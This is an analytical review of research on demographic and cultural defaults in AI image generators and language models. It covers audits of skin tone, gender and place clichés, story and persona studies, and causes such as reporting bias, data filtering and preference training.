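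According to Balestri, a 2023 study by Sourojit Ghosh and Aylin Caliskan found that Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" most resembled light-skinned Western men and least resembled non-binary people and people from outside the West. The model also sexualised women from some non-Western regions.

Balestri's own audit shows how much of this remained in two commercial systems, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, in January 2026. He generated 400 pictures from each of four bare prompts with each system and used a face-analysis program to classify the results. The program classified 95.9% of Gemini's faces and 96.9% of GPT's as white. More than half of the world's population lives in Asia, but the program classified nobody in Gemini's 1,600 pictures and only six people in GPT's as Asian. It classified nobody in Gemini's pictures and 38 people in GPT's as Black.

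The exact percentages depend on whom the program classifies as white. For the prompt "a person", about 18% of Gemini's faces fell into the three darkest of six skin types, compared with 0.2% of GPT's. Balestri attributes some of the darker measurements to blush and warm-toned make-up, since most of Gemini's people were women. The program may also have classified some brown-skinned people as white. This is less of a concern for GPT, because about nine in ten of its faces had one of the two palest skin types.

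The two systems had opposite defaults for gender. The table gives the percentage of men for each prompt, all of which ended with "photorealistic".

| Prompt | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 13.5% | 99.2% |
| "an individual" | 10.2% | 92.0% |
| "a person" | 1.0% | 63.7% |
| "someone" | 0.5% | 27.5% |
| All four | 6.3% | 70.6% |

An average over both systems would have hidden this, because it comes out at 38.5% men, which looks like a mild preference for women.

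The male default in language does not by itself determine what generators draw, because then both systems should have drawn mostly men. Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for an earlier male bias, while OpenAI's system stayed closer to its training data. That explanation is plausible, but the audit couldn't test it because it treated both systems as black boxes.

Even so, the four prompts rank in the same order by share of men in both columns, from "a human being" with the most to "someone" with the fewest. This suggests that the systems share some associations with these phrases, perhaps from how people use them in captions, and that something else sets the overall share of men. An audit with only one bare prompt could therefore be badly misleading. An auditor who tried only "someone", for example, would conclude that GPT Image 1.5 mostly draws women.

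Both systems also drew mainly young adults. The average estimated age was 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT, and children and old people were rare. This roughly matches CLIP, which was least likely to mark age for people between 20 and 50.

### What the rewriting adds

Balestri's audit can't show whether a default came from the image generator or from a language model that rewrote the prompt first. In many commercial products, users can't turn off this rewriting or see the rewritten prompt. But some companies return the rewritten prompt to programmers, which allowed Urman and colleagues to study the rewriting separately in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5.

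The researchers used 280 everyday prompts on 14 subjects, from housing and holidays to politics and policing. They submitted each one once in English with no place named, and once for each of 31 pairings of a language and a place, such as "a living room in Italy" written in Italian. That makes 280 + 280 × 31 = 8,960 prompts for each system.

Defaults can enter when a language model rewrites a bare prompt, before any image is generated. Imagen's language model turned "a couple" into a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset. DALL-E 3's language model turned "a family" into a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father and three children, one Black, one South Asian and one Middle Eastern. The second example looks like the result of an instruction to add diversity. These are single examples, but they show that rewriting can either fill in the usual case or replace it with a much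 rarer one.

To measure how much naming a place changed the revised prompt, the researchers used a program that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. If *e*(bare) is the list for the revised bare prompt and *e*(place) is the list for the revised prompt that names a place, then

contextual markedness = 1 − cos(*e*(bare), *e*(place)).

The score is 0 when the lists match in meaning and rises as their meanings diverge. The researchers averaged it over all the prompts for each place.

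The United States had the lowest score in all three systems, from 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL-E 3, and places in the Middle East and North Africa scored nearly as high. So when a prompt named no place, the systems produced something closer to the United States than to any other place in the test.

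Translation can't explain the whole ranking, because Germany's score with German prompts was the third lowest, below the scores for Australia and India with English prompts.

A high score isn't necessarily a fault, since a living room in Finland ought to differ from one in Texas. The question is whether the additions suit the subject. Urman and colleagues therefore devised a flattening score, which rises when the language model adds the same few words to everything. They first listed the words that each revision had inserted, leaving out place names. They then gave each word a weight that is high if the system often inserted it for one place and seldom for others. A word counted as distinctive if its weight was in the top quarter for that system. The score has two parts:

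- **Prevalence** is the number of distinctive words divided by the number of different words inserted for that place.
- **Spread** is the share of the prompts for that place in which the revision inserted at least one of its ten most distinctive words.

The flattening score averages the two measures. Prompts about Finland in Swedish scored highest, at 0.55 in GPT Image 1.5. Prompts about Switzerland scored above 0.48 in every system, whether they were in German, French or Italian. For these Swiss and Nordic places, only 15–22% of the inserted words were distinctive, but at least one of the top ten appeared in 77–96% of the prompts. "Snow", "alpine" and "chalet" were added almost regardless of the subject. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores.

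The researchers write that only high prevalence together with high spread indicates flattening, but averaging the two doesn't require both to be high. A place with a prevalence of 20% and a spread of 90% scores 0.55, the same as a place with 55% on each. A geometric mean, the square root of their product, would lower the first place's score to 0.42 and leave the second at 0.55. Switzerland and Finland rank highest because of their spread, the component that best captures the problem.

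The lists of distinctive words are full of clichés, such as "pyramid" and "sphinx" for Egypt and "sombrero" and "mariachi" for Mexico. Some of this is inevitable, because the method picks out whatever separates one place from the others. America's list for DALL-E 3 also has clichés, including "eagle", "picket" and "baseball". The stronger evidence is that such details turn up when the request doesn't call for them. Asked for an opposition politician in Australia, DALL-E 3's language model added the Sydney Opera House and a koala. For a person doing sports in Egypt, it described a runner beside the Nile with pyramids in the background.

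### Does the rewriting change the pictures?

An image generator might have drawn the koala without the revision, so Urman and colleagues also compared pictures from original and revised English prompts. The revisions came from GPT Image 1.5, and two open generators, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev, drew the pictures with all other settings kept the same. A vision-language model then described every picture. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that contained certain words.

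| Place | Word in the description | Generator | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | "union" (as in Union Jack) | Flux | 11.7% | 40.1% |
| United Kingdom | "decker" (as in double-decker) | SDXL | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| United Kingdom | "rain" | Flux | 0% | 8.8% |
| Australia | "desert" | Flux | 0% | 14.3% |
| India | "kurta" (a long shirt) | Flux | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| United States | "suburban" | Flux | 1.8% | 12.9% |

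The same generator produced both sets of pictures, so the rewriting must have caused the difference. For each generator, 13 to 15 words became significantly more common with the revised prompts, and only one or two became less common.

America may be the nearest thing to a default in these systems, but the rewriting still adds American clichés when a prompt names the country. With Flux, the rewriting increased the typical distance between a picture's description and the description for the matching bare prompt more for the United States than for the other three countries.

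Image generators also produce stereotypes without prompt rewriting. For India, both generators added details such as the bindi, a mark worn on the forehead, when given the original prompts. Revising the prompts added others, including marigolds and, with Flux, the Taj Mahal. With SDXL, revision did not significantly increase the overall distance between the India pictures and the bare-prompt pictures, probably because the pictures from the original prompts were already so heavily marked. Across all 31 pairings in the commercial systems, on average only 33–46% of the words that distinguished a place's pictures were also among the most distinctive words in its revised prompts. The image generator must have supplied some of the rest, although the model that described the pictures may have added a few.

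The experiment mainly covers four English-speaking countries and one small rewriting model, GPT-5.4 nano, which the researchers chose themselves. They later added a smaller test on Switzerland, which compared pictures from German, French or Italian prompts with pictures from English prompts and from rewritten English prompts, to separate the effect of translation from that of rewriting. Rewriting again added clichés, including fondue and lederhosen. The researchers did not test Finland, Egypt or Mexico, so it is still unknown how much rewriting contributes to the snow, pyramids and sombreros in pictures of those countries.

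## What do language models write when an identity is unstated, and when it is named?

In *Generative AI and the politics of visibility*, Gillespie (2024) tested what chatbots choose when a prompt doesn't specify who falls in love with whom. In March and April 2023, he gave each of five prompts 50 times to four chatbot settings: ChatGPT, Google's Bard, and the "balanced" and "creative" modes of Microsoft's Bing. One prompt asked for a story in which two people meet, fall in love and live happily ever after.

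In a collection of 198 love stories, one was clearly about a queer couple. In 177, the pronouns showed that the couple was a man and a woman. The other 20 left at least one partner's gender open but read much like the rest, with couples such as Alex and Lena.

Another prompt asked for a story about two people whose parents object to their marriage, with an argument at a family gathering on a significant holiday. Again, one story in 200 was clearly about a queer couple. The parents in that story objected because the couple were of the same sex, and sexuality was not the problem in any of the other stories. Of the 154 stories that named the holiday, 139 were set at Thanksgiving, 12 at Christmas, two on the Fourth of July and one at Easter. The chatbots may have responded to Gillespie's location or his use of English, but the prompt did not mention America.

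The default was sometimes a non-dominant group. When the main character faced discrimination at work and went home to cook a favourite meal, the character was a woman in 195 of 200 stories. The chatbots could also depart from their defaults, and wrote about two men in love every time Gillespie asked them to.

He did not treat the counts as statistics because another 200 stories might give different figures. That is a good reason not to quote an exact rate, but the counts still show a strong tendency. If 5% of a chatbot's love stories were about queer couples, the chance of finding at most one among 198 independent stories would be about 1 in 2,000.

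### Half a million stories

Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected a much larger sample for *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, with 500,000 stories about learning, work and love from five 2023 models: ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Every prompt specified an American, but none mentioned race, gender or sexual orientation. Fewer than 3% of the romantic relationships in the stories were non-heterosexual.

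Race was harder to measure, so the researchers estimated it from first names. A character called John counted as 88% White, for example, and one called Maria as 72% Latino. By this method, between 71% and 84% of characters were White, depending on the model and the subject.

Half of the prompts gave two characters unequal roles, such as a star student who helps a struggling one. The table shows how often three names appeared in the stories about learning.

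| Role | Sarah | John | Maria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student in a story without unequal roles | 11,699 | 5,915 | 550 |
| Star student | 10,925 | 5,239 | 364 |
| Struggling student | 5,939 | 3,005 | 13,580 |

In one of Claude 2.0's stories, Maria, who recently moved from Mexico, needs John's help with Spanish, her native language. A detail in the prompt led the model to include a group it otherwise mostly left out, as with the poet at the cultural festival in Ferreira's pilot study.

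The counts for Maria partly reflect the models' tendency to reuse a few names, but other names followed the same pattern. Juan was a struggling student 2,213 times and a star student 12 times, and Ahmed was a struggling student 134 times and never a star.

### Newer models have different defaults

In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in 2024, about 200 times for a short, realistic love story about a nurse. Three other models then classified the stories. On average, they classified 99% as being about heterosexual couples and none as being about same-sex couples.

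Gender defaults vary much more from model to model. According to *The Personality Trap* (2026), GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced mostly women when asked for human-like personas, while two Llama models produced mostly men. GPT-4o made 29% of its personas non-binary. None of the models produced a Muslim or Jewish persona.

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, asked six more recent models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to create an American CEO 30 times each. Between 77% and 100% of the CEOs were women, depending on the model, so none of the models defaulted to a man.

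### Talking animals are still male

Animal stories gave a very different result. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a story in which an animal announces that it must go to a farm, kitchen, river or store. They used seven animals, collected 23,800 stories and recorded the main character's pronouns. Readers of *The Pudding*, an online magazine, had earlier completed almost the same story, always with a river as the destination. The last column here leaves out stories that used "it" or "they", or just repeated the animal's name.

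| Who wrote the story | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of "he" and "she" stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
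| Average of the models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

People also favoured male animals, but much less strongly. The fairest comparison uses only the models' river stories, in which 31.6% of the animals were male and 2.8% were female. In that comparison, people were nearly five times as likely as the models to write about a female animal. OpenAI's newer model, GPT-5.1, wrote about male animals more often than GPT-4o did.

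In the table, OLMo 3 was the most neutral model and also had the highest feminine share among the animals it gendered, while GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and had one of the lowest. This gives little support to Finkley and colleagues' argument that relying on neutral language can make the bias worse by nearly erasing female characters. The results do show that models that often use "it" still default to male when they pick a gender.

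The researchers chose animals partly because they suspected developers had adjusted their models' stories about human jobs but not those about talking animals. The stories with female CEOs are consistent with that suspicion, although they came from later models and a different prompt.

### What English makes a writer reveal

These gender defaults are a hard case for the theory of markedness because English nearly requires writers to mention a character's gender, while mentioning race is optional. A novelist can write a whole book about a woman without mentioning that she is white, but will struggle to write even a few sentences about her without "she" or "her".

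Zheng and colleagues asked six models for stories and character sketches about people in six jobs and 12 countries, and used a program to record what each text explicitly revealed about the main character. Across combinations of country, job and format, the median share of texts that revealed gender was 100% for every model. The median was 0% for each of race, religion and sexual orientation. Zheng and colleagues counted pronouns as evidence of gender but, unlike Shieh and colleagues, did not guess race from names.

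Models can avoid pronouns, but the result is often clumsy. Gillespie asked chatbots for sketches of Riley, whom other students had bullied at school, without giving Riley's gender. The chatbots used "they" in 90 sketches, "he" in 43 and "she" in 12, and avoided pronouns in 52. Bing's creative mode often repeated the name instead, and twice produced the word "Rileyself".

Rewriting a text can also force a model to choose a person's gender. *ProText* (2026) reports that, in a sentence about Eli Thompson cooking dinner for "the husband", a GPT model changed "the" to "her". The original didn't give Eli's gender. Natural English phrasing required "his" or "her", and the model chose the one that made the couple heterosexual.

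Reporting bias depends on writers leaving something out. They may well write "female engineer" more often than "male engineer", but a text about a male engineer will usually call him "he" within a sentence or two. A language model that learns from the whole text is therefore trained on evidence of his gender. An image generator may not be, because it learns from captions, which are short. In Seshadri and colleagues' sample, half of the captions for engineers gave no gender. Uneven mention rates therefore explain gender defaults better in pictures than in stories.

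The same problem arises with love stories. Few novels call their couple "straight", but the pronouns usually make it obvious. If language models rarely write about same-sex couples, it can't be because straight couples go unmentioned in their training text. That text may contain far more stories about straight couples, which would be selection bias.

Markedness could still matter through the labels people attach to stories. If reviewers and booksellers call a book about two men "a gay romance" and a book about a man and a woman "a romance", most stories with the plain label will be about straight couples. A prompt for "a love story" would then work much like a bare prompt for an image. To test this, researchers would need to count such labels in the training text.

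Jakobson's account of the two readings of an unmarked term fits the animals better. Like "lion", "he" has traditionally referred both to males and to individuals of unknown sex. A model could learn from this use to call a bear of unknown sex "he", even with plenty of evidence about female bears. But this habit would also favour male CEOs, so it can't explain why the models' CEOs are mostly female. Training after the initial learning from text is a more likely cause.

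Languages without gendered pronouns, such as Estonian, would be a useful test, because their writers can omit gender as easily as race. In Zheng and colleagues' preliminary test of a DeepSeek model, women were 68% of characters in English and 43% in Chinese. This difference shows that gender defaults depend on the language of the prompt, but it is little evidence about the effect of pronouns, since written Chinese also distinguishes "he" from "she".

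### Is the majority story simply accurate?

Models write mostly about White people and straight couples, and they overrepresent White people relative to the US population. Shieh and colleagues estimated that 71–84% of characters were White, while in the 2020 census 58% of Americans were White and not Hispanic.

The objection is stronger against Gillespie's love stories. In a 2024 US health survey, 94% of adults called themselves straight, 2% gay or lesbian and 3% bisexual. If 2% of love stories were about same-sex couples, a sample of 198 would contain four on average, but about 9% of such samples would contain one or none. His sample is therefore too small to show that the chatbots wrote about same-sex couples less often than they occur.

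Shieh and colleagues' sample is large enough to compare with census figures. Couples of two women appeared at about 28% of the rate expected from the census, and couples of two non-binary people at about 4%. The models therefore underrepresented these couples even allowing for the fact that most couples are heterosexual.

Another problem with the objection is that a collection of stories can be inaccurate even when no single story is. Zheng and colleagues point out that an invented character has no true race or gender, so no single story can be wrong about it. But a model that always chose the most likely kind of couple would write only about straight couples, and its stories as a whole would misrepresent a country where some couples are not straight.

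The models also write too many female CEOs to be accurate. Women are 77–100% of the CEOs in their text, but 33% of American chief executives and 50% of the population. Zheng and colleagues argue that the workforce is the right comparison only if the purpose is to reproduce it, for example in a simulation. For ordinary fiction, they prefer to compare with the country's whole population, but they present this as a choice that needs defending.

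The choice of baseline hardly matters for animals. About half of all bears are female, yet only eight of the 3,400 bear stories used feminine pronouns. It matters more for a setting like Thanksgiving, which might be realistic for an American family quarrel, but many people who use these chatbots live in countries that don't celebrate it.

### When the prompt names a group

Even when a prompt names the group to describe, the model still determines what the description contains. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) used the social sense of markedness to study such descriptions. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 instructions such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They collected 15 responses from each model for every combination of five racial or ethnic groups, three genders and six wordings, for a total of 2,700 descriptions, or personas.

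They then looked for words that were unusually common in the personas of a marked group. They compared each marked racial group's personas with White personas, and each marked gender group's personas with men's. A word counted as distinctive of Black women only if it was unusually common in both comparisons.

Raw frequencies would exaggerate differences between rare words, so the researchers used a statistical method that adds a small number of extra occurrences to both sides. Suppose a word occurs *y*₁ times among the *n*₁ words about one group and *y*₂ times among the *n*₂ words about the other. Let *a* be the number of extra occurrences for that word, based on its frequency in the other personas, and *A* the total for all words. The difference in log-odds is

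*d* = ln[(*y*₁ + *a*) / (*n*₁ + *A* − *y*₁ − *a*)] − ln[(*y*₂ + *a*) / (*n*₂ + *A* − *y*₂ − *a*)].

Dividing by the approximate standard error gives a score:

*z* = *d* / √[1/(*y*₁ + *a*) + 1/(*y*₂ + *a*)].

The researchers kept words with a *z* above 1.96. In an invented example, "resilience" occurs 40 times in 10,000 words about one group and five times in the same number about another. With *a* = 5 and *A* = 10,000, *z* is about 4.3, well above the cutoff. Because every word is tested, some will pass by chance, so the words with the highest scores are the best evidence. Two other methods produced many of the same top words.

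### Compliments that set people apart

The distinctive words were mostly flattering or neutral. GPT-4's personas of Black women featured "strength", "resilience" and "beautiful". Those of Asian women featured "petite", "delicate" and "almond-shaped", and those of Latina women featured "vibrant" and "curvaceous". The words for non-binary people included "gender", "identity", "norms" and "expectations", which suggests that these personas focused mostly on gender.

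In the generated personas, the words "culture", "heritage" and "proud" distinguished several other groups from White people. Cheng and colleagues argue that such words can do harm even when they sound kind. A reader of many such personas would come to associate White people with hobbies and freckles, and these other groups with their heritage. Praise for resilience can also make hardship seem normal for Black women.

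Grice's maxims help explain why praise can backfire. In GPT-3.5's personas, "independent" was distinctive only of women, and "leader" and "powerful" only of Black people. Mentioning a quality for only one group suggests that it is worth remarking on in that group. Listeners in Chi and colleagues' study made the same inference when told that Anahita had thanked her boss and actually meant it.

The pattern also appeared in stories. Apart from explicit descriptions of identity, the only distinctive words for the unmarked groups were plain ones such as "town" and "shop". Stories about Asian characters featured martial arts, and stories about women of colour featured dreams and determination.

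The comparison with human writers is less convincing. In an earlier study, Black and White Americans had described themselves, both as they were and as if they were of the other race. Cheng and colleagues measured what percentage of the words in these texts and in the models' texts came from existing lists of stereotypes. The percentage was higher for the models, but they used only the more positive listed words, such as "tall" and "athletic". People used a wider range, including insulting words.

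By those lists, GPT-3.5's White personas contained more words stereotypically associated with Black people than its Black personas did. The researchers took this as a reason to look beyond fixed lists. The result also weakens their claim that models stereotype more than people do, because that claim depends on the same lists. The claim also covers only two racial groups.

Their method requires researchers to decide in advance which groups are unmarked, so it can't reveal a model's default. A word such as "afro" can also be distinctive because it is an accurate description. The top words for White personas included "white", words for pale skin such as "fair", and "freckles", so naming a usually unnamed group draws attention to its appearance too.

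### Labels, surnames and male nurses

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to five open models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Non-binary personas had the most distinctive words and varied least from one another. Among racial and ethnic groups, Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas stood out most. Although every prompt was in English, up to 10.5% of the Hispanic personas' texts were not, compared with at most 0.8% for any other group.

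Stereotyping also decreased when the researchers conveyed identity through a title and surname, such as "Ms. Hernandez", instead of "a Hispanic woman", or through answers in an interview. This suggests that some of the effect comes from the explicit label. But a surname is a weaker clue, so the model may have been less likely to infer the intended group.

Lutz and colleagues caution that not every distinctive word is a stereotype, but they still consider large differences between self-descriptions a problem, because there is little evidence that real people's race or gender can be recognised from how they describe themselves. *Marked Personas* studied race and gender, but sexuality has a similar effect. *Unequal Voices* (2025) used three separate methods and found with each that models write recognisably different texts for queer and non-queer people.

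When a prompt names one marked feature, the model may add another. Rios-Sialer began some of the nurse stories for Claude 3.5 Haiku with "At the altar, the nurse and his partner". Same-sex couples appeared in 20% of these stories, compared with 1% when the opening said "her partner". Both openings used "partner", so that word can't explain the difference. A few of the stories that began with "his partner" continued without a male nurse. In one, Marcus marries a nurse called Sarah.

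Zheng and colleagues told models to state each character's gender, race, religion and sexual orientation without saying what these should be. They scored the results from 0, for a perfect match with a country's population, to 1. Averaged over race, religion and orientation, the six models scored between 0.51 and 0.61, though they diverged little on religion. A model that made every American character straight would score only about 0.03 on orientation, so the six models almost certainly gave many characters a minority orientation.

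We would expect this if people mainly mention sexual orientation when it is unusual. But an instruction to state four sensitive characteristics may also suggest that the user wants a diverse cast, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

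## How much of a model's default comes from reporting bias?

Captions alone could turn a collection that is 60% white into pictures that are 96% white only if caption writers named the race of about 94% of the people who aren't white. They almost certainly don't, so a default that strong must have other causes as well. The table lists the main candidates and what we would expect to find if each contributed.

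| Cause | What happens | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting bias | Captions name one group more often than another | A generator's default is stronger than the share in its pictures, and rewriting the captions changes it |
| Frequency in the data | The model copies the proportions in its training data | The default matches the pictures, whatever the captions say |
| Selection | People photograph or publish some things more than others | The data differ from the world, and the model may fail even when asked for what is missing |
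| Filtering | Developers' software discards part of the collected data | Proportions change between the raw and the filtered collection |
| Amplification | Training or sampling strengthens the commonest option | Output is more lopsided than even the pictures with bare captions |
| Preference training | Raters reward conventional answers | The model varies less after this training than before it |
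| Developers' choices | Companies adjust the output on purpose | Systems with similar data have different defaults |

Frequency and selection are easy to confuse. A generator may faithfully copy the proportions in its training pictures, but selection can make those pictures very different from the world.

### Clocks and wine glasses

Some objects help to separate selection from description, because pictures of them rarely show the alternative. For example, clocks in advertisements usually show a time near ten past ten, and people who photograph wine seldom fill the glass to the brim.

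*Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad et al., 2026) tested four open image generators on drawing clocks that show particular times. Both hands were within 6 degrees of the right position in fewer than 1% of the pictures, and the generators often drew 10:10 instead. The test used times on the quarter-hour, so a generator that always drew 10:10 would score zero, and one that drew times at random would score about 0.3%. The generators therefore did little better than if they had ignored the requested time. All four date from 2022 to 2024, and the best systems of 2026 may do better.

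The training pictures alone can explain why generators default to ten past ten. Captions rarely mention the time on a clock, whatever the time is, so the mention rates for all times are close to zero and roughly equal. Under the formula, a generator should then draw times in the same proportions as its training pictures, a great many of which show ten past ten.

The failure to draw a quarter to four on request is harder to explain. The training data may have too few pictures of clocks at that time, or too few captions that give the time. The researchers trained one of the generators on pictures of clocks covering the full twelve hours, and gave it the angles of the hands as numbers instead of words. Accuracy rose to between 63% and 78%, depending on who or what read the clocks. Because this training supplied both the pictures and the times, the improvement doesn't show which was lacking.

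The second task is more informative. When asked for a particular fraction of a round object such as a pizza, generators often drew a whole one or an ordinary slice, and they got the amount roughly right only about 20% of the time. Similar training raised this to 89.5%. Accuracy was also high, at 88.8%, for kinds of object that were not in the new training pictures, so a shortage of pictures of those objects with a piece missing can't have been the only obstacle. The generator had also lacked a reliable connection between amount and shape.

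Full glasses probably involve both problems. *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems* (2025) describes commercial generators failing on prompts about an object's state, and its prompts include a full bottle of water and a glass filled with orange juice. People do photograph full glasses of juice, but the caption is likely to be "a glass of orange juice" whatever the level, so a generator has little chance to learn what "full" looks like. Pictures of full wine glasses are also scarce.

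Google's 2022 paper on its generator Parti, *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, called such defaults "strong visual priors" and noted that they are especially hard to override when the rest of the prompt is complicated.

### How well the data predict the default

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) measured how closely gender bias in models follows the make-up of their training data. LAION-400M is a collection of about 400 million captioned web images. The researchers used a program to draw boxes around the people in these images and discarded the smallest boxes, which left about 200 million people in 108 million pictures. Three vision-language models then labelled apparent gender and race in a sample. The researchers trained a faster classifier on the cases where the three models agreed, and used it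 to label the rest. In a check of 648 pictures, the classifier agreed with human labellers about as well as they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.64 against 0.65).

About 42% of the people were men and 35% were women, with the rest unclear or mixed, so men were only 55% of the people whose gender was clear. Girrbach and colleagues write that this imbalance explains why CLIP treats men as the default, but it is too small to produce a strong male default through frequency alone. The evidence that CLIP has such a default is also shaky, as the replication with three sets of faces showed.

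Selection affects what people appear to be doing as well as how many of them there are. In pictures whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime, Middle Eastern people were about three times as common as in the collection overall, while White people were 22% less common. A model trained on these pictures could learn to associate Middle Eastern people with crime even if every caption were accurate.

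To test the link with models, the researchers used a list of 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they calculated the share of pictures showing women, counting only pictures that had the word in their captions and showed either only men or only women. They compared these shares with how strongly CLIP associated each word with pictures of women rather than men, and with the share of women in pictures generated by two early versions of Stable Diffusion.

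A straight line fitted to the data shares accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation between words in CLIP, depending on the test photographs, and for 63% and 64% in the two versions of Stable Diffusion. The results were weaker for a second list of more general words. They were inconclusive for race because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't white.

The 60–70% figure measures how well differences between words in the data predict differences between words in the model. A distortion that affected every word would barely change it. The figure therefore doesn't show that frequency causes that share of gender bias, or that reporting bias can explain only part of the rest.

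Suppose captions for every occupation mentioned the gender of 80% of women and 40% of men, the rates implied by Seshadri and colleagues' figures for engineers. Under the formula, occupations with 25%, 50% and 75% women in the training pictures would have 10%, 25% and 50% in the generated ones. These shares are 15 to 25 points too low, yet a straight line relating them to the training shares would account for 98% of their variation. The LAION-400M result is therefore good evidence that models follow their data from one word to the next, but we can learn almost nothing from it about the size of reporting bias.

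The unexplained part is no better as a measure of reporting bias, because it includes label errors and indirect associations, as when a word often appears beside another word that accompanies pictures of women. Fitting curves instead of straight lines explained only one to three more percentage points.

### The commonest ages were matched worst

If only frequency mattered, CLIP should do best with the kinds of people most common in its training data. Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, using annotations they call PHASE. Online workers labelled the apparent age, gender, skin tone and ethnicity of 35,347 people in about 19,000 pictures from Conceptual Captions, a Google collection of web images. The researchers then had CLIP rank the captions of 4,614 pictures by how well they fitted each picture. The table gives the percentage of pictures for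 which the correct caption came first or in the top ten.

| People in the picture | Pictures | First | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babies and children, under 15 | 350 | 44.0 | 74.0 |
| Young adults, 15–29 | 1,349 | 30.4 | 60.9 |
| Adults, 30–64 | 1,509 | 27.3 | 55.9 |
| Seniors, 65 and over | 128 | 44.5 | 71.1 |
| Lighter skin | 3,166 | 30.2 | 59.9 |
| Darker skin | 318 | 31.1 | 62.3 |
| Men | 1,950 | 32.0 | 63.1 |
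| Women | 1,617 | 30.6 | 59.1 |

Adults were the most common age group but had the worst results, even when the researchers used the same number of pictures for each group. Reporting bias is a natural explanation, because a caption is more likely to mention that someone is a baby or elderly than that someone is 40, and the extra word helps identify the picture. This explanation also fits Wolfe and Caliskan's finding that captions without an age scored highest for people in their thirties. However, babies and seniors took up more of the frame on average, which may have made them easier to match.

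Garcia and colleagues offer the same explanation for skin tone, since writers tend to mention darker skin and leave out lighter skin. But with only 318 pictures of people with darker skin, a difference of 2.4 points could easily be chance. The gender result doesn't fit this explanation. Captions for engineers and mechanics mentioned women's gender more often than men's, so if extra words always helped, women should have been easier to match than men, but they weren't.

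### What the filter throws away

Developers filter the data they collect before training on it. LAION-5B began as about 50 billion pairs of images and text, and DataComp, a similar collection, began as 12.8 billion. Their developers used OpenAI's CLIP to score each pair and discarded those below a threshold. DataComp's threshold kept the top 30%.

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) compared DataComp before and after filtering with an older model's scores. The filter was more likely to remove material related to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men, and more likely to keep material related to Western countries. Some of the groups it removed most often were already scarce in the raw collection, a pattern the researchers call exclusion amplification. Part of a model's default can therefore come from the older model's scores, even if that default was much weaker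 in what people photographed and wrote.

Filtering could also make reporting bias worse. In the invented collection with 570 bare captions for group A and 200 for group B, if the filter kept half of A's bare captions but only a third of B's, A's share would rise from 74% to 81%. This could happen if CLIP gave bare captions lower scores for one group's faces, though its scores for the computer-generated faces suggest that the effect would differ between minorities. Hong and colleagues measured which groups the filter removed, but not whether the captions it kept mentioned those groups more or less often.

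### Raters prefer typical text

Training on human ratings can also strengthen a language model's default. After a model has learned to predict text, developers often collect people's ratings of its answers and train it to produce the kind that raters prefer. If raters prefer conventional answers, the model will become more conventional, even when other answers are just as good.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for this preference in HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness rating. They measured how typical each answer was by the probability that a base model, one without preference training, gave to its words. Raters found the more typical answers more helpful. The weight on typicality was 0.57 with one base model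 and 0.65 with another, both far from zero.

The next step is mathematical. Let α be the weight on typicality, and let β be the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour during training. Among equally good answers, training then gives each answer *y* a probability

*p*new(*y*) ∝ *p*old(*y*)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability from less common answers to more common ones. If α and β are equal, γ is 2, and a split of 60% to 40% becomes 69% to 31%. A very large γ leaves only the most common answer, an extreme case of mode collapse. What the model treats as normal then depends on what raters find familiar and easy to read, as well as on what is frequent.

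The evidence for α has a weakness because, of two equally correct answers, the clearer or better organised one may also be more typical. Raters could then be rewarding clarity, with conventional content as a side effect. Either way, the model's defaults would be much the same.

When asked to name a US state, models kept giving a few answers, such as California and Texas. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked Claude 4 Sonnet for several states with a probability for each, the probabilities were close to how often the states appeared in a large collection of web text. The model had therefore retained information about the other states. But its probabilities reflected how often people write about each state, so prompting it this way would make its answers more varied without removing reporting bias.

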